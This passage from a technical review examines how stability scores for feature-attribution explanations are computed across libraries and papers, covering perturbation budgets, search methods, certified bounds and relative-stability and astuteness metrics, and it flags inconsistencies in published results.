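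Quantus' *Getting Started* guide takes absolute values before summing the channels for the gradient method, but not for integrated gradients. This makes no difference for the greyscale digits in its example, which have only one channel. But on colour photographs, the same code lets positive and negative integrated gradients values from different channels cancel out, which cannot happen with the gradient method.

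### What the software computes

The libraries Captum, Quantus, AttriBench (which compares attribution methods on images) and BEExAI (which evaluates explanations of tabular data) each offer a sensitivity score based on the same idea as Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity. None of the four scales maps to unit length by default.

| Source | Noise | Draws | Scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues | within 0.1 per feature | 50 | each map to unit length |
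| Captum | uniform, within 0.02 | 10 | distance divided by the original map's length |
| Quantus | Gaussian, "bound" of 0.2 | 200 | off; by largest absolute value if switched on |
| AttriBench | uniform, user sets the radius | user sets the number | each map by its largest absolute value |
| BEExAI | uniform, within 0.5 | 5 | distance divided by the length of the noise, times 100 |

If b, c and d in the running example are the results of three separate perturbations, at the same input distances as before, which one is least stable depends on the formula. It is b with Captum's formula, which gives it a score of 0.5, and d with AttriBench's, which gives it 0.379. With BEExAI's it is c, whose score of about 14,100 is 100 times the ratio calculated earlier.

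If the original map is zero everywhere, Captum divides the change by 1 instead of by the map's norm, so the score for that input is an absolute change. Averaging it with the scores of other inputs then mixes absolute and relative changes.

For a single row of data, BEExAI's score estimates the local Lipschitz constant, apart from the factor of 100. For a whole table, the code divides each row's change by the length of the noise added to all the rows together. That length grows with the square root of the number of rows, so testing 10,000 rows instead of 100 makes the score about ten times smaller for equally stable explanations. BEExAI scores are therefore comparable only between tables with the same number of rows.

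*FRInGe* (2026) also divides by the length of the noise, after scaling the maps to unit length, and still calls the result max-sensitivity. For images this hardly affects the ranking of methods, because random noise over so many pixels has nearly the same length every time. But with noise of up to 0.02 in each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, the typical length is about 4.5, so dividing by it makes the scores about 4.5 times smaller.

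Descriptions of normalization in Quantus conflict, but Python uses the default in the function's signature, so normalization is off unless the user turns it on. The term "bound" does not fit Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and the documentation lists a norm for the denominator without stating which vector it applies to.

One version of the Quantus tutorial uses different settings, with normalization, absolute values, uniform noise within 0.1 and 10 draws. It reports 0.39 for the gradient method and 0.25 for integrated gradients. But the code for the gradient score compares integrated-gradients maps of the original images with gradient maps of the noisy images. A second calculation does the reverse, comparing gradient maps of the originals with integrated-gradients maps of the noisy images, and gives 0.36. The 0.39 and 0.36 scores partly measure the disagreement between the two methods,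 so they are not evidence that the gradient method is less stable.

The library version can also affect scores. According to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 made division by the largest absolute value the default scaling function because the old default treated positive and negative scores differently. Scaling them separately can turn (10, −1) into (1, −1), which makes a feature that counts slightly against the prediction look as important as the main feature supporting it. Version 0.4.2 fixed an unspecified problem in the max-sensitivity code. The list runs to version 0.6.0, so "computed with Quantus" does not fully specify how a score was computed unless the version is also given.

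Quantus can also divide the scores by their root mean square, which is meant for comparing distances between methods. The resulting distances are √d times those between maps scaled to unit length, or 28 times for a digit image. This normalization therefore ranks methods the same way as scaling to unit length, as long as their maps have the same number of features.

Papers can also describe normalization ambiguously. Gevaert and colleagues write that they scale maps to unit norm and then measure the l-infinity distance. If "unit norm" means the l2 norm, the dense map from the earlier example moves by 0.004 and the sparse one by 0.05. If it means the l-infinity norm, both maps move by 0.18. The l2 reading therefore favours dense maps, whereas AttriBench favours sparse ones because it scales by the largest value and measures l2 distance.

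### The mismatch in Yeh and colleagues' results

Missing or inconsistent scaling can also be hard to spot in published results. For example, as mentioned earlier, Yeh and colleagues give two different max-sensitivities for gradient times input, 0.56 and 2.32, and the second is too large for unit-length maps. The other rows help narrow down the cause.

| Method | Max-sensitivity, main comparison | Max-sensitivity, appendix | Infidelity, main comparison | Infidelity, appendix |
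| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 2.42 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 2.05 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 0.26 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the gradient-based methods have different sensitivities, and their infidelity barely changes. This would fit a change in how the tester scaled the gradient-based maps, because Yeh and colleagues multiply each explanation by a best-fitting factor before calculating infidelity, which cancels its overall size. Dividing by the largest value or by the original map's length could easily produce distances above 2. But the figures don't show which scaling the appendix used, or whether the perturbations also differed. The ratio between the two sensitivities ranges from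 4.1 to 6.5, so no single factor converts one to the other.

The discrepancy affects the ranking. Both SmoothGrad versions are more stable than SHAP in the main comparison but look about five times less stable in the appendix.

It also makes the benefit of adversarial training hard to judge. In the appendix, the sensitivity of gradient times input falls from 2.32 for the ordinary network to 0.21 for an adversarially trained one, while SHAP's falls only from 0.35 to 0.23. Yeh and colleagues' analysis suggests that adversarial training makes gradients smaller as well as smoother. If the gradient-based maps were unscaled, some of the drop for gradient times input would come from smaller scores rather than more stable explanations.

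## The size of the perturbation and how it is searched

Two testers who scale the attribution maps in the same way and use the same distance measure can still rank the same methods differently, because one may allow larger perturbations of the input or search more thoroughly for the worst one.

### When the budget decides the ranking

Suppose that explanation A stays the same until the input has moved by 0.02 and then jumps by 1. Explanation B changes steadily, by 3 times the distance the input has moved. Their max-sensitivities depend on the budget r:

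| Budget r | A | B | More stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | A |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | A |

The order reverses at r = 0.02 and again at r = 0.33, so a comparison at only one budget could favour either explanation. The local Lipschitz constant doesn't reflect the second reversal. From r = 0.02 upwards it is 50 for A and 3 for B, so B looks more stable even at r = 0.5, where B's map can move further than A's.

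If the tester knows that measurement error is around 0.1, the middle row is the relevant one. Otherwise, a curve of the score against the budget is more informative than any single value. True worst-case stability cannot improve as the budget grows, because the larger ball contains every input in the smaller one. If a published curve shows an improvement, the search missed a worse input at the larger budget.

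Ghorbani and colleagues plot such curves for 512 ImageNet photographs, with l-infinity budgets of up to 8 brightness levels out of 256. At a budget of 8, when every pixel is randomly moved up or down, on average less than 30% of the top 1000 pixels stay in the top 1000 for simple gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Unrelated maps would share about 2%, so the maps before and after the change still have a lot in common. Random changes also mostly preserve the heatmap's overall shape and mainly affect small local groups of pixels.

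Optimized changes lower both top-1000 overlap and rank correlation far more than random noise of the same size, while keeping the predicted label the same and the confidence nearly the same. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The earlier ImageNet averages from Kamath and colleagues give an idea of the gap for this method, at 0.31 after random noise and 0.05 after an attack.

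### What random sampling misses

Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random perturbations. To see how far this estimate can fall short of the true maximum, suppose that the change in an explanation is proportional to the sum of the changes in the 784 pixels of a digit image. If each pixel can change by up to r, the largest sum is 784r, reached when every pixel changes by r in the same direction.

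In a random draw, most of the pixel changes cancel out. If each change is uniform between −r and r, it has a standard deviation of r/√3, so the sum has a standard deviation of √784 × r/√3, or about 16r. The largest of 50 such sums is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, which is 40r. That is only 5% of the worst case, and more draws help surprisingly little:

| Random draws | Typical largest sum | Share of the worst case |
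| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40r | 5% |
| 10,000 | 65r | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 81r | 10% |

Moving each pixel by exactly r, up or down at random, raises the result for 50 draws to about 70r. But a tester who changes one pixel at a time can find the right direction for every pixel with fewer than 800 explanations, and then reach exactly 784r. The example shows that how the tester chooses the draws matters much more than how many there are, though real explanations are not this simple.

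Sampling works better for tabular data with few features. With five features instead of 784, the best of 50 draws reaches about 3.1r out of a possible 5r, or 62%. Sampling can also work well for images when the perturbations that greatly change the map fill a reasonable part of the ball. In the earlier ReLU example, 5% of the perturbations of x = 0.09 overturned the map. Fifty draws would have a 92% chance of including at least one of these, but ten draws would have only a 40% chance.

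Ghorbani and colleagues explain the role of dimension with a model that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the pixels. The relative change in its gradient is proportional to w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, where w holds the weights and δ the pixel changes. If every pixel changes by ε with the same sign as its weight, this sum is ε times the l1 norm of w. If the signs of the changes are random, the sum's magnitude is typically around ε times the l2 norm.

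If all the weights have the same size, the ratio between the two is √d, which is 28 for a digit image, 55 for a 32 × 32 colour photograph and 388 for a 224 × 224 one. This fits their finding that the small CIFAR-10 photographs were more robust to attack than the ImageNet ones.

### Searching for the maximum

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next input, favouring inputs where the score could be high. The method needs no derivatives, so it also works for LIME and SHAP. They allowed 200 explanations per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because those take longer to compute.

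A shorter search can only make a method look more stable. This favored LIME and SHAP, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola still concluded that methods of this kind are less stable than gradient-based ones. The unequal search lengths therefore don't undermine that conclusion, although some of the measured instability may come from LIME's own sampling noise. For digit images, 200 explanations is fewer than one per pixel, so the true maxima are probably well above the reported ones.

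Gradient search is much more efficient. It calculates how the distance between the maps responds to each pixel, then adjusts all the pixels at once. In the example with 784 pixels, a single step would reach the worst case. However, the method works only if the explanation changes smoothly with the input. The gradient map of a ReLU network is constant between the boundaries where units switch on or off, so its derivative there is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace the ReLUs with a smooth curve during the search, then test the result on the original network. LIME and SHAP generally provide no usable gradient for the search.

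*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic search, which only needs to compute explanations. It starts with 1,000 random perturbations and gives each a fitness value, which is higher the more the explanation changes but negative if the predicted class changes. The search then picks parents in proportion to their fitness, swaps half the pixels between two parents, randomly alters a few more, and repeats this for 500 rounds.

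They compared this search with random sampling, giving both 500,000 perturbed inputs per image:

| Images | Values per image | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, genetic | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 12,288 | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17 |

Random sampling found less than half of the known maximum in every case, even with ten thousand times as many draws as Yeh and colleagues used. The gap grows with the number of values per image, as expected from the argument about dimension, though the networks and budgets also differ. Huang and colleagues describe random sampling as the approach of both Yeh and colleagues and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimization, which the comparison doesn't test.

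The same experiment reveals a problem with estimating the local Lipschitz constant by random sampling. For the digits, the sampled constant is 2.77. Dividing the sampled max-sensitivity of 15.2 by this gives 5.5, which is the typical l2 length of uniform noise within 0.3 per pixel. Since random noise over so many pixels has nearly the same length every time, the sampled Lipschitz constant is just max-sensitivity in different units. It doesn't test the closer inputs that make the ratio useful. (The paper gives the digit budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another, but only 0.3 fits these figures.)

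Genetic search takes a long time when the explanation method is slow. Based on the running times that Huang and colleagues list, 500,000 explanations of a digit image would take about 10 seconds with gradient times input, 3.6 hours with SHAP and 14 hours with LIME. These times may help explain the limit of 40 explanations in the earlier study.

### How often a large change happens

Users can't tell from a worst case how likely they are to encounter it. Huang and colleagues therefore report two measures. Both use the Pearson correlation between the original and perturbed maps, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together in proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. The worst-case measure is the lowest correlation that the genetic search finds without changing the predicted class. The probabilistic measure is the share of all inputs within the budget that keep the class but have a correlation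 below 0.4, a threshold taken from a rule of thumb in a medical journal. They also measure the reverse problem, in which the class changes but the explanation doesn't.

If this share is one in 100,000, plain sampling needs about 100,000 draws to find a single case. Subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering, reaches rare cases in stages:

1. Draw a set of perturbed inputs at random and sort them by how much the explanation changes.
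2. Keep the top 10% and use the smallest change among them as a threshold. A random input has a probability of 0.1 of passing it.
3. Take many small random steps from the inputs that passed, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold or leaves the budget, until the set is full again.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches the change of interest, then multiply the probabilities of all the stages.

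Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give one in 100,000.

For digits, Huang and colleagues estimated a probability of about 5 in a million from 15,000 samples, where plain sampling would need 11 million for the same expected error. But this count excludes the 250 random steps used to generate each new sample, and every step requires an explanation. Including them brings the total to roughly 3 million, so the saving is nearly fourfold rather than 750-fold. The saving is much larger for much rarer events. An event in the CelebA experiment with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ would need roughly 8 million explanations instead of 9 × 10¹⁴.

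The two measures can rank methods differently. The table shows results for a ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap by weighting the signals in the network's last convolutional layer.

| Method | Lowest correlation found | Probability of a correlation below 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.038 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| DeepLIFT | 0.021 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gradient times input | 0.017 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
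| Grad-CAM | 0.004 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Grad-CAM is last by worst case but second by probability. The same reversal occurs on one of the other three networks, MobileNetV2.

Neither column gives a strong reason to prefer one of these methods. For all four, the search found a practically unrelated map, so the differences between 0.004 and 0.038 hardly matter. The probabilities differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, but even the highest is so low that a user would almost never see such a change by chance. All four methods are therefore fragile against an attacker but very stable against random noise of this size, at least by the 0.4 criterion.

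For LIME, however, about 70% of random perturbations on digits lowered the correlation below 0.4, with 200 samples per explanation. LIME first groups the pixels into regions, and slight noise can change the grouping. When Huang and colleagues kept the regions fixed, the probability of falling below 0.4 dropped to about 10⁻¹⁵, and the lowest correlation found rose from almost 0 to 0.36. They conclude that unstable explanations result from the geometry of the model and not from the explanation methods, but this experiment suggests that the method is the cause for LIME on digits.

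Fixing the regions had a more mixed effect on CIFAR-10. The probability fell from about 2% to less than 10⁻⁴³, but the genetic search still found an explanation with a correlation close to zero. A tester who used only random noise would miss this explanation and conclude that the problem was solved.

### Certified bounds

Every search gives a lower bound on the true maximum, because a better search might find a larger change. A certified bound is an upper bound on that maximum. If the two bounds are close, the tester knows the worst case fairly precisely.

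Wang and Kong's *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* starts with the matrix of the rates at which each attribution score changes with each pixel. This matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most ξ, its largest singular value. If the attribution map changes linearly near the input, an l2 perturbation of size ε can therefore move the map by at most ξ × ε.

Multiplying this bound by √d, as with the Lipschitz constant earlier, extends it to an l-infinity budget but makes it 55 times larger for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and Kong obtain a tighter version by using the fact that most entries in a matrix derived from these rates are close to zero.

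These bounds assume linearity, so they are not strict guarantees. In some of Wang and Kong's experiments, up to 6.2% of the l2 attacks exceeded the basic bound. They then enlarge the bound for inputs where the map changes more than predicted in the direction that should change it most. No attack exceeded the enlarged bound, but checking one direction can't rule out a larger change in another.

For integrated gradients under l-infinity attacks, the bounds were 1.4 to 4.8 times the average distance that the attacks achieved. For gradient times input, the one l-infinity bound in the main results was about 10 times that distance. For l2 attacks, the bounds were up to about 11 times the average distance. Some of the l2 gap may reflect weak attacks, because those experiments used a standard attack on predictions rather than one aimed at explanations. The bounds can still be useful for comparisons.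 On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks, ranking six training methods by bound gives the same order as ranking them by attack result, except that two adjacent methods swap places.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify top-k overlap. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1 and average them over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging limits how quickly a score can change. If the input moves by at most ρ in l2 distance, feature i is certain to stay at or above feature j when

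Φ(Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ sⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the averaged scores and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, for example, a feature with a score of 0.80 stays above every feature with a score of up to 0.70.

Applying this test to the 60th and 140th highest scores is enough to certify an overlap of at least 60 out of 100. If fewer than 60 of the top 100 features remained, at least 41 others would enter, and at least one of those would come from below rank 140. That feature would have to overtake one of the original top 60, which the test rules out.

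The tester must estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 50 copies, the usual number for SmoothGrad, the sampling error alone requires a gap of at least 0.79 between the two scores. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies. The guarantee was still practically worthless for their scaled version of SmoothGrad, so they developed a variant that sets the highest gradient scores in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. Its certificates are useful but don't apply to the ordinary gradient maps that most people use.

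The certified changes are also very small. Levine and colleagues use an l2 distance of 0.03 for ImageNet, which allows one colour value to change by about 8 brightness levels, or every value by about a fiftieth of a level. Changing every value by 8 levels, the largest budget quoted above from Ghorbani and colleagues, gives an l2 distance of about 12, or 400 times as much. At the larger perturbations in their CIFAR-10 experiments, Levine and colleagues found that the certified overlap was well below the overlap that remained after their attacks.

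Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels individually. They explain 100 noisy copies of an image and record whether each pixel is among the top K% each time. A pixel is certified only if the probability of one answer is above 75%, after allowing for sampling error. The majority answer is then certain to stay the same for any change to the image within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75), which is 0.10 at their usual noise level of σ = 0.15. The stability score is the share of certified pixels.

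They tested 12 methods. For maps computed at the level of input pixels, RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the model's output, had the highest share, followed by LRP. The share was close to zero for simple gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients. For most methods, the share fell as the radius increased.

The noise used to obtain the certificate has a typical l2 length of 58 for a 224 × 224 colour image, nearly 600 times the certified radius of 0.10. A method can therefore have a share near zero because its maps react to strong noise, even if they hardly change within that radius.

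A high share of certified pixels can also be misleading. When Anani and colleagues calculated simple gradients and guided backpropagation at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, both methods produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. These maps had very high shares of certified pixels but were no better than chance at locating the right object in a collage of four photographs.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that existing certificates rely on heavy smoothing and are often too conservative. They propose a probabilistic guarantee that works for any attribution method and report that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. For users who face ordinary noise rather than an attacker, a more informative bound is probably worth the loss of certainty.

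### Natural corruptions

Real images also change in ways that a small budget doesn't cover. If a scanner reduces contrast by 10% around mid-grey, black pixels become brighter by about 13 levels, which exceeds an l-infinity budget of 8, although most viewers would hardly notice. JPEG compression and contrast reduction each produce only one altered image per setting, so the tester has nothing to search.

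Each kind of test answers a different question:

| Perturbation | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise within a budget | How much does the explanation usually change when the input is slightly noisy? |
| Search within a budget | How far could someone deliberately change the explanation? |
| Subset simulation | How likely is random noise to cause a change of a certain size? |
| Certified bound | What change is impossible within a certain radius? |
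| Natural corruption | Does the explanation survive a particular scanner, sensor or file format? |

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared natural and adversarial changes on three medical datasets, with eight networks and ten explanation methods. The natural changes were JPEG compression, lower contrast and speckle noise (graininess caused by irregularities in the sensor or electronics). Many explanations were unstable even when people could not see the change.

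One group of methods was clearly more robust under attack. Under natural corruption, the result depended on the comparison score. Some methods kept their highlights in the same area, while others better preserved the attribution values of individual pixels. A hospital that wants explanations to survive image compression therefore can't choose a method only by how well it performs against attacks. Repetto and colleagues recommend using several comparison scores, which makes sense here because a doctor looking for a suspicious area may not care about the exact value of each pixel's attribution.

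Even different kinds of random noise can give different results. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested training methods that make networks smoother. These methods made gradient maps more stable under Gaussian and Laplace noise, which change many pixels slightly. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a few pixels completely black or white, only three at the lowest level tested. The methods still helped against it, but two of them, smoother activation functions and a penalty on curvature, helped less than they did against the other kinds of noise. One likely reason is that a network's smoothness close to the original image gives little protection when a pixel jumps from black to white.

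## Scores that allow for changes in the model

Most of the scores described so far count any change in the attribution map as instability, and at most require that the predicted label stays the same. But a model can predict the same label while its output, or the way it computes that output, changes a lot. A faithful explanation should then change too. Several newer scores therefore try to account for changes in the model's behavior.

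### What an unchanged label can hide

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that the label is a weak check on a model's reasoning, since even a two-class classifier that guessed at random would repeat its label half the time. The paper tests this with a two-part model. The first part picks 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second receives only those words and classifies the sentence as positive or negative. The picked words show what the model used, so no attribution method is needed to find this out.

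A search then replaced 10% of the words with similar ones, keeping the label but making the words the model picked as different as possible. It found a version for 31.8% of the sentences in which the model picked none of the words it had picked originally, even counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% of the words replaced, the share was 50.5%.

In a 20-word sentence the model picks about four words, and two random picks of four would share no word 38% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can give the same label based on entirely different words, but not how often ordinary small changes have this effect, because the search looked for the worst case.

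### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, give a similar example with a small network. All the perturbed inputs keep their class, but some of them produce hidden-layer values that resemble those of the other class. They propose three scores, each a maximum over perturbed inputs x′ with the same label as x:

- relative input stability (RIS) = ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖
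- relative representation stability (RRS) = ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖
- relative output stability (ROS) = ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here h(x) contains the values in a hidden layer and z(x) contains the logits. The divisions inside the norms are element by element, so the numerator is the norm of the percentage changes in the attribution scores. If a denominator falls below a small constant, the constant replaces it. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

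ROS divides by the absolute change in the logits, not the percentage change. In the earlier logistic regression, the gradient scores all fall by about 90% when the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. With five features, the numerator is 0.90 × √5 = 2.0. The logit rises by 2.3, so ROS is 0.87. But *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, describes ROS as relative to the change in predicted probabilities. The probability rises by 0.009, which would make the score 223.

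Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on three tabular datasets about credit risk, bail and income. They explained 100 test points per dataset and perturbed each one 50 times. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable by RRS and ROS, beating the others by 12.7% on average. Median RIS was lower than median RRS and ROS for every method, but this is little evidence about stability because the three denominators measure different things.

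*OpenXAI* applied the scores to logistic regression on eight datasets and got a very different ranking:

| Method | Log RIS | Log ROS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Gradient | 3.16 | 2.91 |
| Gradient times input | 3.37 | 4.49 |
| SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP, random scores | about 10 to 15 | about 10 to 15 |

SmoothGrad went from first place to the same range as random scores. If the logarithms are natural, its RIS is at least 3,000 times that of integrated gradients. The type of model doesn't explain the reversal, since Agarwal and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the most stable by RRS and ROS for logistic regression on the income data.

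One possible reason is random sampling. All the methods in the last row draw random numbers, and the other three do not. Sampling noise doesn't shrink when the perturbation does, so dividing it by a tiny change in the input or output can give a very large ratio. The result would then depend heavily on the size of the perturbations and the number of samples per explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues also derive a bound: RIS is less than RRS times the layer's Lipschitz constant times ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖. None of their measurements violated it, but the proof treats element-wise percentage changes as if they were the length of the change divided by the length of the vector. Suppose a layer computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. This preserves lengths, so the Lipschitz constant and ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖ are both 1. Moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.01, 0.99) changes the first input by 1% but doubles the second hidden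 value, from 0.007 to 0.014. RIS is then 100 times RRS, which violates the bound.

### How percentages inflate small scores

The same element-wise division causes a bigger problem in the numerator. An attribution score that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change, however unimportant the feature is. The table compares the numerator with the earlier scaling by the original map's length. The last row adds a sixth, nearly irrelevant feature to map a and changes nothing else.

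| Change from map a | Element-wise relative change | Length of change ÷ length of original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b (every score times 1.5) | 1.12 | 0.500 |
| c (scores of features 2 and 4 swapped) | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| d (score of feature 1 falls from 10 to 7) | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Sixth feature rises from 0.001 to 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.00007 |

Measured as a percentage, the change in the irrelevant feature is more than three times as large as a 30% drop in the most important one. If the irrelevant feature's original score had been exactly zero, the result would be infinite, because the small constant is applied only to the denominator. Many attribution maps contain exact zeros. For example, gradient times input gives black pixels a score of zero.

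The random control shows how unstable the resulting averages can be. It draws each score from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the expected percentage change between two independent draws is infinite. An average over test points then depends mostly on the original score closest to zero. Medians avoid this unless every map has some scores near zero.

Small input values distort RIS in the opposite direction. If a standardized feature has the value 0.01 and noise moves it to 0.06, the input has changed by 500%. The large denominator then makes the explanation look stable.

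### Which change in the model counts

Even without these numerical problems, RRS and ROS may not detect a change in how the model reaches its output. The earlier function max(x₁, x₂) equals exactly 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but its gradient map correctly flips between them, so ROS is very large. An unchanged output, like an unchanged label, does not guarantee that the model reached it in the same way.

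RRS is meant to catch such cases, but its value depends on the chosen layer, and hidden values can change without affecting the prediction. Suppose a network contains extra hidden units that react strongly to noise but have outgoing weights of zero. Removing them would leave every prediction and gradient map the same, yet RRS would rise because its denominator would shrink.

### Astuteness

Explainer astuteness, which Khan and colleagues introduced, takes another approach. It is the probability, mentioned earlier, that two nearby inputs have explanations within a chosen Lipschitz bound λ:

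astuteness = P( ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

Both inputs come from the data distribution. The score itself contains nothing about the model, but the model's smoothness can guarantee a minimum value for it. Suppose that for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs, the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Methods that remove one feature at a time compute

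φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without feature i).

When x moves to x′, each of the two terms changes by at most L × ‖x − x′‖, so each score changes by at most 2L × ‖x − x′‖. With d features, the whole map changes by at most 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖ in l2 distance. Astuteness is therefore at least 1 − α when λ = 2√d × L. For SHAP, λ is the same, but the probability guarantee may be weaker. For RISE, λ is √d × L, and the proof requires the model to be smooth for all nearby pairs.

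This argument requires the model to be smooth also on inputs with missing features, which may be very different from the data. Khan and colleagues state a condition of this kind for SHAP but say that methods removing one feature need no extra assumption. Those methods seem to need it too, because a model could be constant on all real inputs but vary sharply when feature 1 is set to zero, and the score of feature 1 would then also vary sharply.

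The bound can also be loose. For a digit image, λ is 56 times L. Across the datasets, models and methods that Khan and colleagues tested, the average gap between guaranteed and measured astuteness ranged from 0.003 to 0.761, out of a possible 1. Their experiments still support the general link between smooth models and stable explanations. When they trained the same four-layer network with stricter limits on its Lipschitz constant, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ for all three methods tested.

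These experiments set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs in the training data count as "nearby". Most stability tests use much smaller, barely visible changes.

Khan and colleagues also compare astuteness with published RIS scores for SHAP and LIME, on four datasets with two models each. The same method scores better on both metrics in five of the eight cases, which is hardly better than chance, although Khan and colleagues say that the two metrics generally agree.

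### Normalized astuteness

Astuteness depends on λ, and there is no obvious value to choose. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, avoid this choice. They increase λ until astuteness reaches 1, rescale the λ axis so that this point is at 1, and take the area under the astuteness curve. They interpret a larger area as a sign of a more robust method.

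The area has a simple formula. For each pair of inputs, let the ratio be the distance between the maps divided by the distance between the inputs. Astuteness at λ is the share of pairs with a ratio of at most λ, so the area under the rescaled curve is

normalized astuteness = 1 − (mean ratio / largest ratio).

The score therefore doesn't measure how large the ratios are, only how far the largest one exceeds the average:

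| Method | Ratios for five pairs | Mean | Largest | Normalized astuteness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 12 | 0.67 |
| C | 200, 200, 200, 200, 1200 | 400 | 1200 | 0.67 |

Method B is never more stable than method A but gets a much better score, and method C is 100 times less stable than B but gets the same score as B. An explanation that changes at a constant rate, such as the gradient of x², gets the worst possible score of 0.

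For a two-layer network on handwritten digits, Simpson and colleagues report scores of 0.950 for SHAP, 0.717 for integrated gradients and 0.677 for LIME. These scores mean that the largest ratio is about 20 times the mean for SHAP and three to four times the mean for the other two, not that SHAP is more stable.

Some of the supporting figures are also inconsistent. On a small artificial problem, SHAP has a mean local Lipschitz estimate of 0.0414 and an average sensitivity of 0.7564. The paper defines the first as the maximum of a ratio and the second as the mean of the same kind of ratio. A maximum cannot be smaller than the mean over the same neighbours, so the two figures must come from different neighbours.

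Normalized astuteness removes the need to choose a bound, but it also discards the information the bound provided. Plotting the original curves for maps scaled to unit length would keep that information, as would reporting the λ at which astuteness reaches, say, 95%.

### Filtering by the model's output

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, don't divide by the model's change. They use it to decide which inputs to compare. An input x̃ counts as similar to x if it meets two conditions, where F_y is the logit of the class predicted for x:

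|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the expected l2 distance between the attribution map of an input x and the maps of similar inputs. A lower value is better.

The similar inputs come from a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns 100 random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Here the real images are about 1,500 copies of the test image, so the generator learns to produce close variants of it. Extra training terms keep the predicted class the same and control the logit. Each test image needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

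The published formula for the logit term doesn't match its description. The term is zero when the logit has fallen by δ or more and largest when the logit hasn't fallen at all, so it pushes the generated images away from the original output. This could be a misprint, since the reported logits stay within δ.

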